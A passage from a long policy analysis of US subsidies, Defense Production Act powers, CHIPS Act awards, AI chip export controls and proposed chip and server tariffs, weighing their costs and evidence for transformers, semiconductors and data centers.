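The 48C credit covers up to 30% of the cost of a qualifying project. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 provided $10 billion for it, and transformer makers had to compete for that money with every other kind of advanced energy project. The government awarded $4 billion in March 2024 and the remaining $6 billion in January 2025, so it cannot hold another round unless Congress raises the limit.

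Any eligible producer can claim the 45X production credit, and officials don't choose among projects. That makes it simpler than 48C, but it also pays existing factories for what they already make, like the subsidy on all 30 units in the example. The owner of a new plant has to pay for construction before receiving any credit, and runs the risk that Congress will repeal it.

Credits can also reward the wrong stage of production. A 45X credit goes to the company that assembles the final product, even if it imports the parts. Senator Sherrod Brown complained at a hearing in March 2024 that some of the money was going to China in this way. If Congress extended the credit to distribution transformers, it would encourage assembly and so raise demand for scarce core steel without increasing the supply. Companies that the Department of Energy consulted after 2022 favored incentives to expand production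 of electrical steel, including GOES, an approach that fits the targeting principle better.

### How the Defense Production Act works

Title I of the DPA covers priority orders, which companies must accept. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must first find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government could not otherwise meet defense needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market.

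A priority order makes the other buyers in the queue wait longer. Suppose a factory makes 60 transformers a year and has 120 orders waiting. If the government moves 10 new orders to the front, the buyers who placed them avoid a two-year wait, and everyone behind them waits two months longer. This can be worthwhile if a military base needs the transformer more than the next customer does, but it doesn't relieve the shortage.

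Priority orders can raise the output of one product if the government applies them further up the supply chain. Contractors pass the priority on to their suppliers, so a transformer factory could move to the front of the queue for steel or machinery. Manufacturers have told the Department of Energy that some capacity for grain-oriented electrical steel (GOES) was going to steel for electric vehicles instead. Shifting it back would produce more transformers and fewer electric motors. A priority order would not add steelmaking capacity, and the government would have to be right about which product matters more.

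Title III of the Defense Production Act provides funding to add capacity. A loan helps a company that has customers but cannot borrow cheaply, while a purchase commitment helps one that could borrow but fears its new factory will sit idle. If the government promised to buy up to 10 transformers a year at $5 million each for five years, it could owe as much as $250 million. If other buyers took them all, the government would pay nothing, and its promise would still have helped get the plant built.

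Title III can also support businesses outside the United States, because the law counts those in Canada, and in some circumstances those in Britain and Australia, as domestic sources. The government could therefore use Title III to help a transformer plant in Quebec, whereas a tariff on all imports would tax the transformers that plant sells to American utilities.

#### Findings and waivers

Before offering grants, purchases or purchase commitments, the president has to determine that certain conditions exist, including ones about the aid's cost-effectiveness and the country's reliance on foreign suppliers, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department of Energy Action* (2026). The president also has to notify Congress of the shortfall. Spending more than $50 million in total on one shortfall requires an act of Congress.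 That sum is a third of what Siemens Energy is spending on one factory in North Carolina.

Presidents often waive these limits. The law allows this in a national emergency, or when the president determines that a shortfall would severely impair national defense. Biden waived them in February 2023, and Trump waived them in all five of his energy determinations of April 20, 2026, including the one on grid equipment.

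The waiver removes a useful check, because the Department of Energy no longer has to make the law's findings for each award or do the market and cost analysis behind them. Trump did find that the domestic energy industry could not meet defense needs in time without federal action, but he made that finding for whole sectors. A sector can need help even if a particular company in it would have built its plant anyway.

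#### Money and expiry dates

A determination only makes a project eligible, and Congress still has to provide the money. Akin Gump stresses that the April determinations came with no new funding, and expects the department to draw on its existing loan programs and the 2021 infrastructure law.

Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the DPA since fiscal year 2020, but $10 billion of that was for the pandemic. The law also makes it hard to save up for a large program, because at the end of each fiscal year the DPA Fund has to return any uncommitted balance above $750 million to the Treasury, excluding money appropriated that year. $750 million is enough to support several transformer factories but would cover little of the cost of an advanced chip plant. The Pentagon has asked for about $30.4 billion in DPA money for fiscal year 2027. The largest amounts it lists are for chemicals,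 minerals and munitions.

Most of the DPA's powers expire unless Congress renews them. In December 2025 Congress moved the expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Congress then extended them only to December 11, 2026, in a stopgap spending law that the president signed in early September, as GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported.

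Congress has renewed the DPA at least 53 times since 1950, so the powers are unlikely to end permanently. But they lapsed in October and November 2025, and for most of a year from October 1990. During a lapse, the government would struggle to start new Title III projects. A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the powers to September 2031. It passed the House Financial Services Committee by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, but no senator had introduced a companion bill by mid-August.

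### The CHIPS Act

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 is a much larger subsidy program. It provided $52.7 billion, of which $39 billion was for manufacturing incentives, mostly grants. Companies applied to the Commerce Department, which negotiated preliminary terms with each one, signed a final award months later and paid in installments as the company met construction and production milestones. Recipients had to accept ten-year limits on expanding chipmaking in China. The department completed its first major award only in November 2024, more than two years after the law passed.

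The law also created an investment tax credit for chip plants and factories that make chipmaking equipment. Congress raised the rate from 25% to 35% in 2025. A company that spends $20 billion on a qualifying plant can now claim $7 billion without negotiating with anyone. For the largest projects, the credit is usually worth far more than the grant.

Both parts of the program are near their end. Commerce was due to receive incentive money only through fiscal year 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*. The tax credit covers only plants whose construction begins before December 31, 2026.

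That deadline weakens one argument for tariffs, that the threat of them led TSMC to build in the United States. TSMC broke ground in Arizona in December, less than four weeks before the credit closes to new projects. If all of the $100 billion that TSMC added to its plans in July qualified, the credit would be worth $35 billion. A subsidy of up to that size gave the company a strong reason to build in the United States, and to start this year, even without a tariff threat.

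#### Equity stakes

The Trump administration has used some of these programs to buy shares in companies. In August 2025 Intel agreed to give the government a stake of about 10% in return for $8.9 billion, which earlier federal awards had already promised it. Intel received the cash sooner than planned, and the revised agreement dropped its project milestones. Taxpayers got an asset they would not otherwise have had, but the government lost a tool for making sure that Intel built the factories.

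The Pentagon used the DPA in a similar way. In July 2025 MP Materials, which mines rare earth elements, announced that the Pentagon would buy $400 million of its preferred stock under Title III and become its largest shareholder. The Congressional Research Service notes that the DPA doesn't explicitly mention equity investments. H.R. 7688 would allow them only if the government ends up with less than 15% of the company and the company can't raise the money privately on reasonable terms. A Senate defense panel has proposed an oversight board for the Pentagon's stakes (Williams, 2026, *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*).

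### Paying for plants that firms would have built anyway

*Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2026) provides the best evidence against the most common objection to subsidies, that companies take the money for plants they already planned. It compares how employment changed after the law in counties that had chip factories and in similar counties that did not. Depending on the comparison, the chip counties gained 110 or 180 more jobs each in the core semiconductor sector, which amounts to about 15,000 to 16,000 jobs nationally. Rough calculations suggest another 15,000 to 30,000 jobs in related sectors. The study covers 149 counties with chip plants, according to Brookings' *Employment impacts of the CHIPS Act* (2025).

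Eric Verhoogen concludes from these results, in Columbia SIPA's *Faculty Spotlight*, that companies were not simply collecting money for things they would have done anyway. The study partly supports him, since employment rose faster where the law's benefits were likely to go. But it measures jobs, and many new workers at a chip company may be preparing a plant that has yet to ship anything. Its evidence on total employment and economic output in the counties is mixed.

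A bigger difficulty is timing. Erten and colleagues found that the gains began in June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier version of the bill, and they interpret this as companies hiring in anticipation of the law. But there was also a severe global chip shortage in 2021, which gave chipmakers a reason to hire with or without a subsidy. Comparing chip counties with other high-tech counties removes the effect of a general technology boom, but not of a boom in chips alone. The study makes it likely that the CHIPS Act added some jobs, but it doesn't establish how many, and it doesn't measure how many additional wafers the country produced.

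Dividing the law's $52.7 billion by 30,000 to 45,000 jobs gives about $1.2 million to $1.8 million per job. This figure is crude because the law also funds research, the government had not spent all the money by the time of the study, and the $52.7 billion excludes the tax credit. Even so, the program is not a cheap way to create jobs, though Congress wanted a secure supply of chips more than jobs.

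A subsidy lowers the cost of a plant but does not supply customers for its chips, so demand still matters after a company wins an award. The Congressional Research Service reports that customer demand appears to have shaped the schedules of some plants that won CHIPS money, and that environmental planning may have delayed others. In February 2025, after winning the largest award, Intel postponed the opening of its first Ohio factory to 2030 or 2031.

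Governments can reduce the waste by asking companies to prove their need. Commerce promised to examine CHIPS applicants' plans closely and to make sure the companies were "not padding their models to ask for outsized incentives", according to a January 2025 story on MarketBeat. But Commerce has to infer plans that the companies already know. Paying only for new capacity helps, as in the transformer example, and so does taking back money from companies that miss their targets. An equity stake lets the government recover part of the cost if a company that would have built anyway prospers, but it doesn't increase chip production.

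### Who gets the money

Subsidies also let politicians choose the recipients. In July 2025 Congress put $1 billion into the DPA. Republicans wrote the law without directions on how to spend the money, in order to comply with budget rules. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) traced the funding in the weeks before the November midterm elections. The Department of Energy announced $42 million for a gas pipeline to New York alongside Representative Mike Lawler, a Republican in a close race. It announced up to $50 million for power lines in Virginia and West Virginia with another Republican whose seat looked vulnerable. Vice President JD Vance promised support for a Texas oil refinery while campaigning for the party's Senate candidate there.

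The mix of projects is better evidence of whether politics decided the awards than the ceremonies are, because administrations of both parties like to announce popular projects before an election. The department had earlier set aside up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants and up to $75 million for a coal export terminal in California. Coal could therefore take half of the $1 billion, although transformers were also eligible.

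The problem predates the Trump administration. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act*, a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, that presidents of both parties have used the law to subsidize favored industries under an ever wider definition of national defense. The Biden administration, for instance, spent some of its DPA money on electric heat pumps. Tariffs have the same problem if officials can exempt individual companies, as Lutnick proposes.

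An automatic tax credit such as 45X also pays companies that need no help. Officials awarding grants can turn those companies away, but they have much more room to favor their friends. H.R. 7688 would keep the grants but restrict how officials use them. It would abolish the president's power to waive the DPA's requirements and bar aid to companies in which the president, the vice president or their close relatives own 20% or more. It would also limit each subsidy to one year, with renewals of up to 180 days if the president justifies them to Congress. The time limit would make favoritism harder to sustain, but a one-year production subsidy is of little use to a company whose factory will take three years to build.

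## The case for export controls

Export controls are meant to limit a rival's compute by denying it the few inputs it cannot make itself, not to build factories at home as tariffs and subsidies do. The United States chose to restrict chips and chipmaking equipment in 2022 because American companies lead in designing both, as the Washington think tank CSIS explains in *Collateral Damage*.

### How the controls work

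The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls and uses performance thresholds to decide which chips need a licence. The main measure is total processing performance, which is how many trillion operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. Since October 2023, AI chips that score 4,800 or more have needed a licence for China, and so have some weaker chips with high performance relative to their area.

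Companies respond to thresholds by designing chips just below them. The 2022 rule also counted how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia sold versions with slower links in China. BIS dropped that test a year later and tightened the others. Nvidia then made the H20, which scores only about 2,400 but has fast memory, which matters a great deal for running finished AI models.

A company that wants to sell a chip above the threshold has to apply for a licence, and the outcome depends heavily on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant shows why its sale should be an exception, whereas case-by-case review has no such default. The government can therefore loosen a control considerably by changing the review policy, without moving the threshold.

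BIS also keeps an Entity List of named companies, such as Huawei. Sellers need a licence to supply a listed company with many goods that other Chinese companies can buy freely. But a listed company can get those goods through a subsidiary or partner that is not on the list. In February 2026 members of Congress told the Commerce and State Departments that controls on named firms could not replace countrywide limits on the most important chipmaking tools, as Esposito and Sergi report in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (2026).

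#### Goods made abroad

The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made in other countries, such as the chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. It applies to a foreign-made chip if the manufacturer used certain American technology or software, or equipment derived from it, and the chip is going to a destination or buyer that the rule covers. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools or software, so TSMC needs a US licence to make an advanced AI chip for Huawei, even if the chip never enters the United States. Commerce adapted the rule for use against Huawei in 2020 and extended it to advanced chips for China in 2022.

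Foreign companies comply with US export controls because they could lose access to American tools, software and customers. This gives the US government great power over TSMC, but less over a company that can replace its American parts. American officials also can't easily inspect a foreign factory without the local government's help.

Another reason allied governments have to join is that their companies sell some of the same goods. If an American firm stops selling etching tools to a Chinese factory but its Japanese competitor, Tokyo Electron, does not, the American firm loses the sale and the factory still gets its tools. The United States can threaten to apply the foreign direct product rule to Japanese and Dutch equipment. But an ally that adopts its own controls can enforce them through its customs officers and courts, and its companies have less reason to remove American parts from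 their products.

#### Smuggling and rented chips

Chips still get past export controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country without importing any. Esposito and Sergi describe a Shanghai startup that used Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors under an arrangement routed through Indonesia. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a rule against this practice that BIS issued on November 16. Chip exporters and data centers must now check whether anyone in China or another arms-embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. Sales of advanced AI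 chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need new licences, because Lutnick judged the risk of diversion there unusually high.

### Why supporters want to refuse the chips

Chinese chipmakers cannot meet domestic demand for good AI chips, so supporters of export controls argue that imported chips mostly add to China's compute instead of replacing Chinese chips.

Suppose Chinese factories make 500,000 AI chips a year, each half as fast as an H200, for a total equal to 250,000 H200s. Importing 750,000 H200s would quadruple the year's supply. Now suppose that blocking those imports makes Chinese companies invest more at home, which adds the equivalent of 150,000 H200s a year. China would need five years of that extra output to make up for one year of blocked imports. If the imports stay blocked, China gets less new compute each year than it would have with them, until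 the extra domestic output reaches the equivalent of 750,000 H200s a year.

How soon that happens depends on what limits Chinese chipmakers. A ban on American chips helps them grow if they lack customers, but extra customers will not help much if they lack lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory. Controls on chips therefore work better alongside controls on the equipment and memory needed to make them.

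The political case is mostly about the military. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has accused Nvidia of fighting to sell millions of chips to Chinese military companies. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, warned Congress that the H200 would help China with nuclear weapons design, cyber warfare and autonomous drones. Many Democrats agree. Senator Elizabeth Warren said at the December hearing that she had not met a single American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI technology against the United States (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

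This argument is stronger for some military uses than for others. An army that needs a few thousand chips to design weapons or analyze images can probably smuggle them in or use Chinese ones. Smuggling hundreds of thousands is much harder, so the controls are better suited to limiting how many large AI models Chinese companies can train and how widely they can run them.

### Lost sales, substitutes and foreign sellers

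Nvidia has the most to lose from the controls and has been their leading critic. Jensen Huang has estimated that the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion a year. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that conceding it was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Huang argued in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that the United States does best when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has publicly opposed Mast's bill to restrict sales and made a similar argument about keeping other countries on American technology.

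The argument for selling chips to China depends on software as much as on chips. Developers who write programs for Nvidia's chips find it expensive to switch to another company's. If Chinese developers have to use Huawei's chips, they will fix the faults in Huawei's software and write tools for it, and Huawei can then offer customers in other countries a better product. Selling to China could prevent this, but only if the Chinese government lets Chinese companies keep buying.

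Lost sales may also mean less research. If a company spends 20% of its revenue on research and loses $10 billion of Chinese sales, its research budget falls by $2 billion unless it finds other customers or accepts lower profits. The loss does more damage if a foreign competitor takes the sales and spends the money on its own research. RealClearWorld's *The Limits of U.S. Export Controls on China* (2025) argues more generally that broad restrictions may do the United States more harm than good, and calls for narrower ones.

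CEPA, another Washington think tank, cites the machine-tool industry of the 1980s as a precedent. The United States tightened its export controls after the Soviet Union used imported machine tools to make quieter submarine propellers. CEPA says the tighter controls drove American toolmakers out of business and left the country dependent on foreign suppliers. But those toolmakers were already losing customers to cheaper and better Japanese machines, and the tools the Soviet Union used came from a Japanese company, Toshiba Machine, with Norwegian control systems. The episode is at least as good an argument for getting allies to join the controls as for having fewer of them.

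Export controls have more drawbacks when policy changes often. In May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for chip sales around the world. It drafted another rule on global sales and withdrew it in February 2026. Esposito and Sergi argue that each reversal makes the United States look like a less reliable supplier and pushes China further toward self-sufficiency. Chinese buyers who expect a control to return have a reason to invest in substitutes even while they can buy American chips.

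### What studies of firms have found

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, studied American suppliers with customers among the Chinese companies under US export controls. The suppliers stopped selling to those customers, as the government intended, but struggled to find new ones at home or in friendly countries. The report estimates the resulting fall in the suppliers' market value at $130 billion. Another version of the study, *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, also found that the suppliers' profitability and employment fell, and that they became more likely to drop Chinese customers the government had not targeted. It found no evidence that supply chains moved back to the United States or to its allies.

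The $130 billion measures what investors expected when they sold the shares, not lost profits. It may also be a poor guide to 2026, because makers of AI chips now have more orders than they can fill, while a supplier in an ordinary year may have no other buyer for the goods it planned to sell to China. The government also picks its targets in sensitive industries, and suppliers to those industries may have fared differently from other suppliers even without the controls.

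The 2014 controls on exports to Russia are a cleaner test, because they followed Russia's actions in Ukraine and had little to do with how American exporters were performing. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a 2026 working paper from the US Census Bureau, finds that those controls made American firms less likely to export the targeted goods to Russia. But Russia bought much less American technology than China does, so the result is a poor guide to the size of American firms' losses in China. The paper also finds that the share of US exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024, so any cost per sale now applies to more sales.

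Critics' larger fear, that lost sales will slow American innovation, has less support so far. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined research spending, patent filings and earnings calls since 2017 at 30 leading chip companies in the United States and allied countries. It found no substantial evidence of harm. But the AI boom raised many of these companies' revenues in the same years. If a company's research budget grew from $5 billion to $7 billion, the study would not show whether it would have reached $7.5 billion without the controls.

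The two findings are compatible, because a company can become less profitable and still protect its research budget. Marco Macchiavelli, who co-wrote the New York Fed study, debated the issue in CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*. His opponent conceded that the controls hurt profits, but argued that they should be judged by how American companies do compared with foreign competitors. By that standard, controls work only if they also stop companies outside the United States from selling to China.

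Evidence on the Chinese side comes mainly from patents. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares patent applications in fields affected by American restrictions with applications in other fields, before and after the restrictions. American applications in China fell by 12% to 40% relative to the unaffected fields, while applications there by Chinese and other foreign inventors did not fall significantly. Chinese companies filed fewer patents abroad, perhaps because a smaller American market gave them less reason to innovate for export.

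Patent counts are a rough guide to technological progress. An American company may stop applying for Chinese patents because it can no longer sell its products there, and a Chinese company may file more because officials reward it. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) instead estimates whose science Chinese inventors use. It links 6.4 million Chinese patents to 38 million scientific papers through 2.3 million shared phrases, and counts which countries' papers contain those phrases. It finds that Chinese inventors increasingly rely on Chinese science. This trend does not show that the chip controls have failed, because a country can have excellent science and still be unable to manufacture an EUV machine.

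None of these studies estimates how much compute China would have had without the controls. Chinese companies bought extra chips and tools before the rules took effect and used them for years afterwards, so a study of only the first year or two would understate the damage. It would also miss substitutes that take a decade to develop.

### The 25% charge on chips bound for China

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25%. BIS issued the implementing rule in January 2026. It moved chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if they score below 21,000 for processing performance and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to Pillsbury's *Trump Administration Takes Several Trade Actions Targeting Advanced AI Semiconductors*. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's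 Blackwell B200, which scores about 36,000, does not.

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government charges an import duty instead of an export fee. The easier review applies only to chips exported from the United States, so Nvidia has to import the H200 from Taiwan before sending it to China. The January 2026 chip tariff applies when the chips arrive in the United States. Importers can normally reclaim duty on goods they re-export, but Trump's proclamation rules that out. Pillsbury suggests that companies might still avoid the duty with a temporary import bond, which lets goods enter duty-free for testing before they leave again.

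The licences require an independent American laboratory to test samples of the chips in the United States. The exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from chips for American customers. It must also confirm that the chips are not for military use, and the buyer must have procedures to prevent unauthorized remote access. Total shipments of a product to China cannot exceed half of what the company has shipped to American customers. If Nvidia has delivered a million H200s in the United States, it can send at most 500,000 to China, and that limit stops rising once American customers move to newer chips.

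Together, the licence and the duty replaced a ban on sales with a charge. The duty on a $30,000 chip is $7,500. A Chinese company that cannot buy anything as good at home may well pay it, and then China has the chip. The charge also gives the government a financial reason to approve more sales. The duty rests on Section 232, so Esposito and Sergi go too far when they complain that no statute supports the arrangement, but Congress never voted on it as a whole.

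### What happened to sales

Companies applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals included sales to Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon designates as Chinese military companies. Mast published the figures on November 19 while campaigning for his own bill, but they come from the government's licensing records.

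Far fewer than 879,000 chips seem to have reached Chinese data centers. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, and the 25% duty on them would be $600 million. Duty on all 879,000 would have been about $6.6 billion.

The main obstacle by then was the Chinese government, which restricted H200 imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. Several large Chinese internet companies got about 10,000 chips each, while around 600,000 were reportedly in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. At $30,000 each, those 600,000 chips would be worth $18 billion, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales in that quarter, or the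 estimate is too high.

Nvidia told investors on November 17 that it had stopped shipping the chips and had no plans to resume, but did not say why. It has left Chinese data-center revenue out of its forecast, as Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*.

These events weaken Nvidia's case for selling. American permission did not keep Chinese companies on American chips, because their own government wanted them to use Chinese ones. The events also weaken the claim that the American controls are what drives China to develop substitutes, since China kept developing them after the United States relaxed the controls. The earlier controls may, however, have convinced Chinese leaders that they could not depend on American suppliers.

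### The bills in Congress

Congress has moved in the opposite direction from the president's January rule. That month, Mast's committee approved the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress 30 days to review licences for advanced AI chips, as it already does for arms sales, and it could block them. The bill would also require BIS to refuse licences for any chip more powerful than the H200, and to automatically refuse new chips that come close to that limit, so that companies can't design chips to fit just under it. The House voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would apply export controls to rented chips.

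By July, Senate leaders were preparing to add the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act to the annual defense bill, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The Chip Security Act would make companies track advanced chips after export. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking tools in China and give allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

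The bills gained support in November, after allegations that Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore, had diverted chips to China. Huang has said he did not believe Megaspeed was doing this. The Speaker of the House said a consensus for limits was growing, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Senator Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

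Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last one the three bills needed to go into the defense bill. The version now planned would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and cover remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centers. Negotiators softened the MATCH Act so that toolmakers would need US permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than being completely banned from servicing them.

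Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so including the measures in it gives them a good chance of becoming law but doesn't guarantee it. In 2025 the Senate included the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers first claim on advanced chips, but negotiators removed it from the final text after Nvidia and the White House opposed it.

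## The case for open trade with allies

Export controls on China depend on the cooperation of Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese companies, and American data centers depend on the same countries for equipment. Some analysts conclude that the United States should stop imposing tariffs on its allies' goods. They argue that high prices and full order books already give manufacturers reason to expand, so governments can help most by removing tariffs and other obstacles to construction, such as long waits for permits and custom designs.

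### Who holds this view

Few of these analysts want completely free trade. In June 2025 Joseph Webster and Jessie Yin of the Atlantic Council opposed new tariffs on AI components from partners such as Taiwan and Mexico, but they support export controls and the CHIPS Act. Edoardo Campanella and John Haigh, both at Harvard, argued in the Taipei Times that the United States has to rely on its alliances because nobody could recreate ASML quickly. They also want subsidies for American factories and duties against subsidized Chinese chips.

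The trade association CCIA has the most direct commercial interest. Its members, which include Google and Meta according to 정's *美, 반도체·서버·노트북에 추가 관세 검토* (2026), would pay much of any tariff on servers. CCIA also funded CSIS's *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, as the brief discloses. The think tank ITIF, which technology companies partly fund, wants the government to remove the existing 25% chip duty. ITIF's *Section 232 Semiconductor Tariffs Could Undermine US Economic Growth* (2026) points out that the United States makes only 12% of the world's chips and that most of the new American plants are years from opening.

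### Why demand and allied supply might be enough

Companies as profitable as SK Hynix already have a strong reason to sell more, and a tariff on their products doesn't strengthen it. Rhodium Group's *Trump Has A Bold Vision for Artificial Intelligence. Tariffs Could Wreck It* adds that companies invest only where the economics make sense, whatever their governments promise, and that tariffs on equipment make American plants less attractive. If an EUV machine costs $200 million, a 25% duty would add $50 million to the cost of an American chip plant, and no American company makes the machines.

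Speeding up permits is more promising. CSIS finds that an American chip plant takes over three years from the start of permitting to first production, about a year and a half longer than a plant in Taiwan. Opening a plant that makes 20,000 wafers a month 18 months sooner adds 360,000 wafers, and faster permitting costs taxpayers very little. Finding workers may be harder. The American chip industry will need nearly 115,000 new employees by 2030, and CSIS warns that about 67,000 of those jobs could go unfilled.

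The obstacle with transformers is the variety of designs. If utilities agreed on a few common designs, factories could build the same models repeatedly and utilities could share spares. Utilities could also buy from a plant in Mexico or South Korea without paying for new engineering each time. Some sites would still need custom units because of their voltage or lack of space.

Advocates of open trade also argue that American plants cost too much to run, but a tariff could easily outweigh the extra cost. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, has said that chips cost 50% more to make in Arizona than in Taiwan. Nvidia, however, sells its processors for many times what TSMC charges to make them. If TSMC charged $1,000 for a processor that sells for $30,000, making it in Arizona would add $500, while a 25% duty on the full price would add $7,500. The stronger argument against the tariff is that it cannot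 make a factory open sooner, so companies would pay it for years before they had an American alternative.

Webster and Yin also argue that American tariffs could push Southeast Asian countries toward China and make them less willing to stop chip smuggling. Their evidence is thin. It includes President Xi Jinping's visit to the region in April 2025, which produced a call for AI cooperation with Malaysia, and a rise in Taiwanese chip exports to Malaysia, which they admit may have an innocent explanation. Taiwan responded to tariff threats by promising to invest in the United States.

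### What a tariff on chips and servers would cost

Hsiao reported $143.2 billion of computer imports for the first half of 2026, or about $286 billion at an annual rate. Without the data-center exemption, a 25% duty on that amount would be about $72 billion a year. For comparison, the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) puts this year's data-center spending by the largest cloud companies at roughly $700 billion.

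The $72 billion is the tax companies would owe if they imported as much as before. The Treasury would receive the money, so the loss to the country as a whole would be smaller. The tax bill could grow quickly because servers are getting more expensive. CCIA found that the number of processing units imported from Mexico fell 24% in the first eight months of 2026 compared with a year earlier, while their total value more than doubled.

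#### Why CCIA's estimate is higher

CCIA estimated in October that a 25% tariff on chips and servers would cost the United States about $180 billion a year in lost investment and output, because companies would cancel data centers, delay them or build them abroad. The $72 billion figure measures a different cost.

CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (June 2026) explains the method. Computing equipment makes up 78% of data-center spending, and CCIA assumes that 80% of that equipment comes from abroad. Multiplying these two shares by the 25% duty gives a 15.6% tax on building a data center. On $2.25 trillion of planned spending from 2026 to 2030, the duties would total $351 billion, or about $70 billion a year, which is almost the same as the estimate from import figures.

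CCIA then assumes how much construction the tax would stop:

| Builder | Share of planned spending | Share of its plans lost |
|---|---|---|
| Large cloud companies using their own money | 60% | 10% |
| Developers that rely on borrowing | 30% | 40% |
| Others | 10% | 20% |

Together these make up 20% of all planned spending, or $450 billion over five years ($90 billion a year). In October, CCIA updated the model with larger spending plans for 2027 to 2031, and the loss doubled to $900 billion ($180 billion a year). If CCIA still assumed that the tariff would stop 20% of construction, the new plans must have totaled about $4.5 trillion.

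CCIA's estimate depends more on its cancellation rates than on the 80% import share, which Stan thinks is the most important assumption. CCIA took that share from the middle of a World Trade Organization range of 70% to 90%, and using either end only changes the tax to 13.7% or 17.6%. Halving the cancellation rates would halve the estimate. CCIA offers little evidence for these rates beyond one large Texas project that ended in March 2026 under financial strain, when no such tariff was in force.

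CCIA probably overstates the loss of computing capacity too. It counts a data center as lost even if the owner opens it after the five years or builds it in Canada. It also leaves out the shortage of power equipment. If transformers limit construction, a cancelled project frees its transformers for another one, so total construction falls by less than 20%. CCIA cites a Bloomberg report that almost half of the American data centers planned for 2026 face delays because of supply problems.

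ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* estimates that a 25% chip tariff would reduce GDP by a cumulative $1.6 trillion over ten years. ITIF's estimate covers the whole economy and CCIA's covers only data centers, so their similar totals do not confirm each other.

#### What the duty does to one project

Suppose a data center costs $1 billion and servers make up 60% of that. If the builder imports all the servers and the suppliers pass on the whole duty, a 25% tariff adds $150 million, or 15%, to the total cost. A company with a fixed budget can then build about 13% less than it planned (1/1.15 ≈ 0.87).

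The result depends on servers' share of data-center spending and on who bears the duty. CCIA puts that share at 61% and CSIS at 52%. At 52%, the cost rises by 13% and the same budget buys about 11.5% less. If the share is 60% but suppliers absorb half of the duty, the cost rises by 7.5% and the same budget buys 7% less.

Suppliers may absorb more of the duty than CCIA expects. It predicts that they will pass on nearly all of it because American buyers have no domestic alternative. But Nvidia had a gross margin of 75% in its 2025 fiscal year, so it could afford to absorb some of the duty, and if it already charged as much as buyers were willing to pay, passing on the duty would lose it sales. Still, it would have little reason to cut prices for Americans if buyers elsewhere would take the same chips at full price.

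#### The worst case and the likely one

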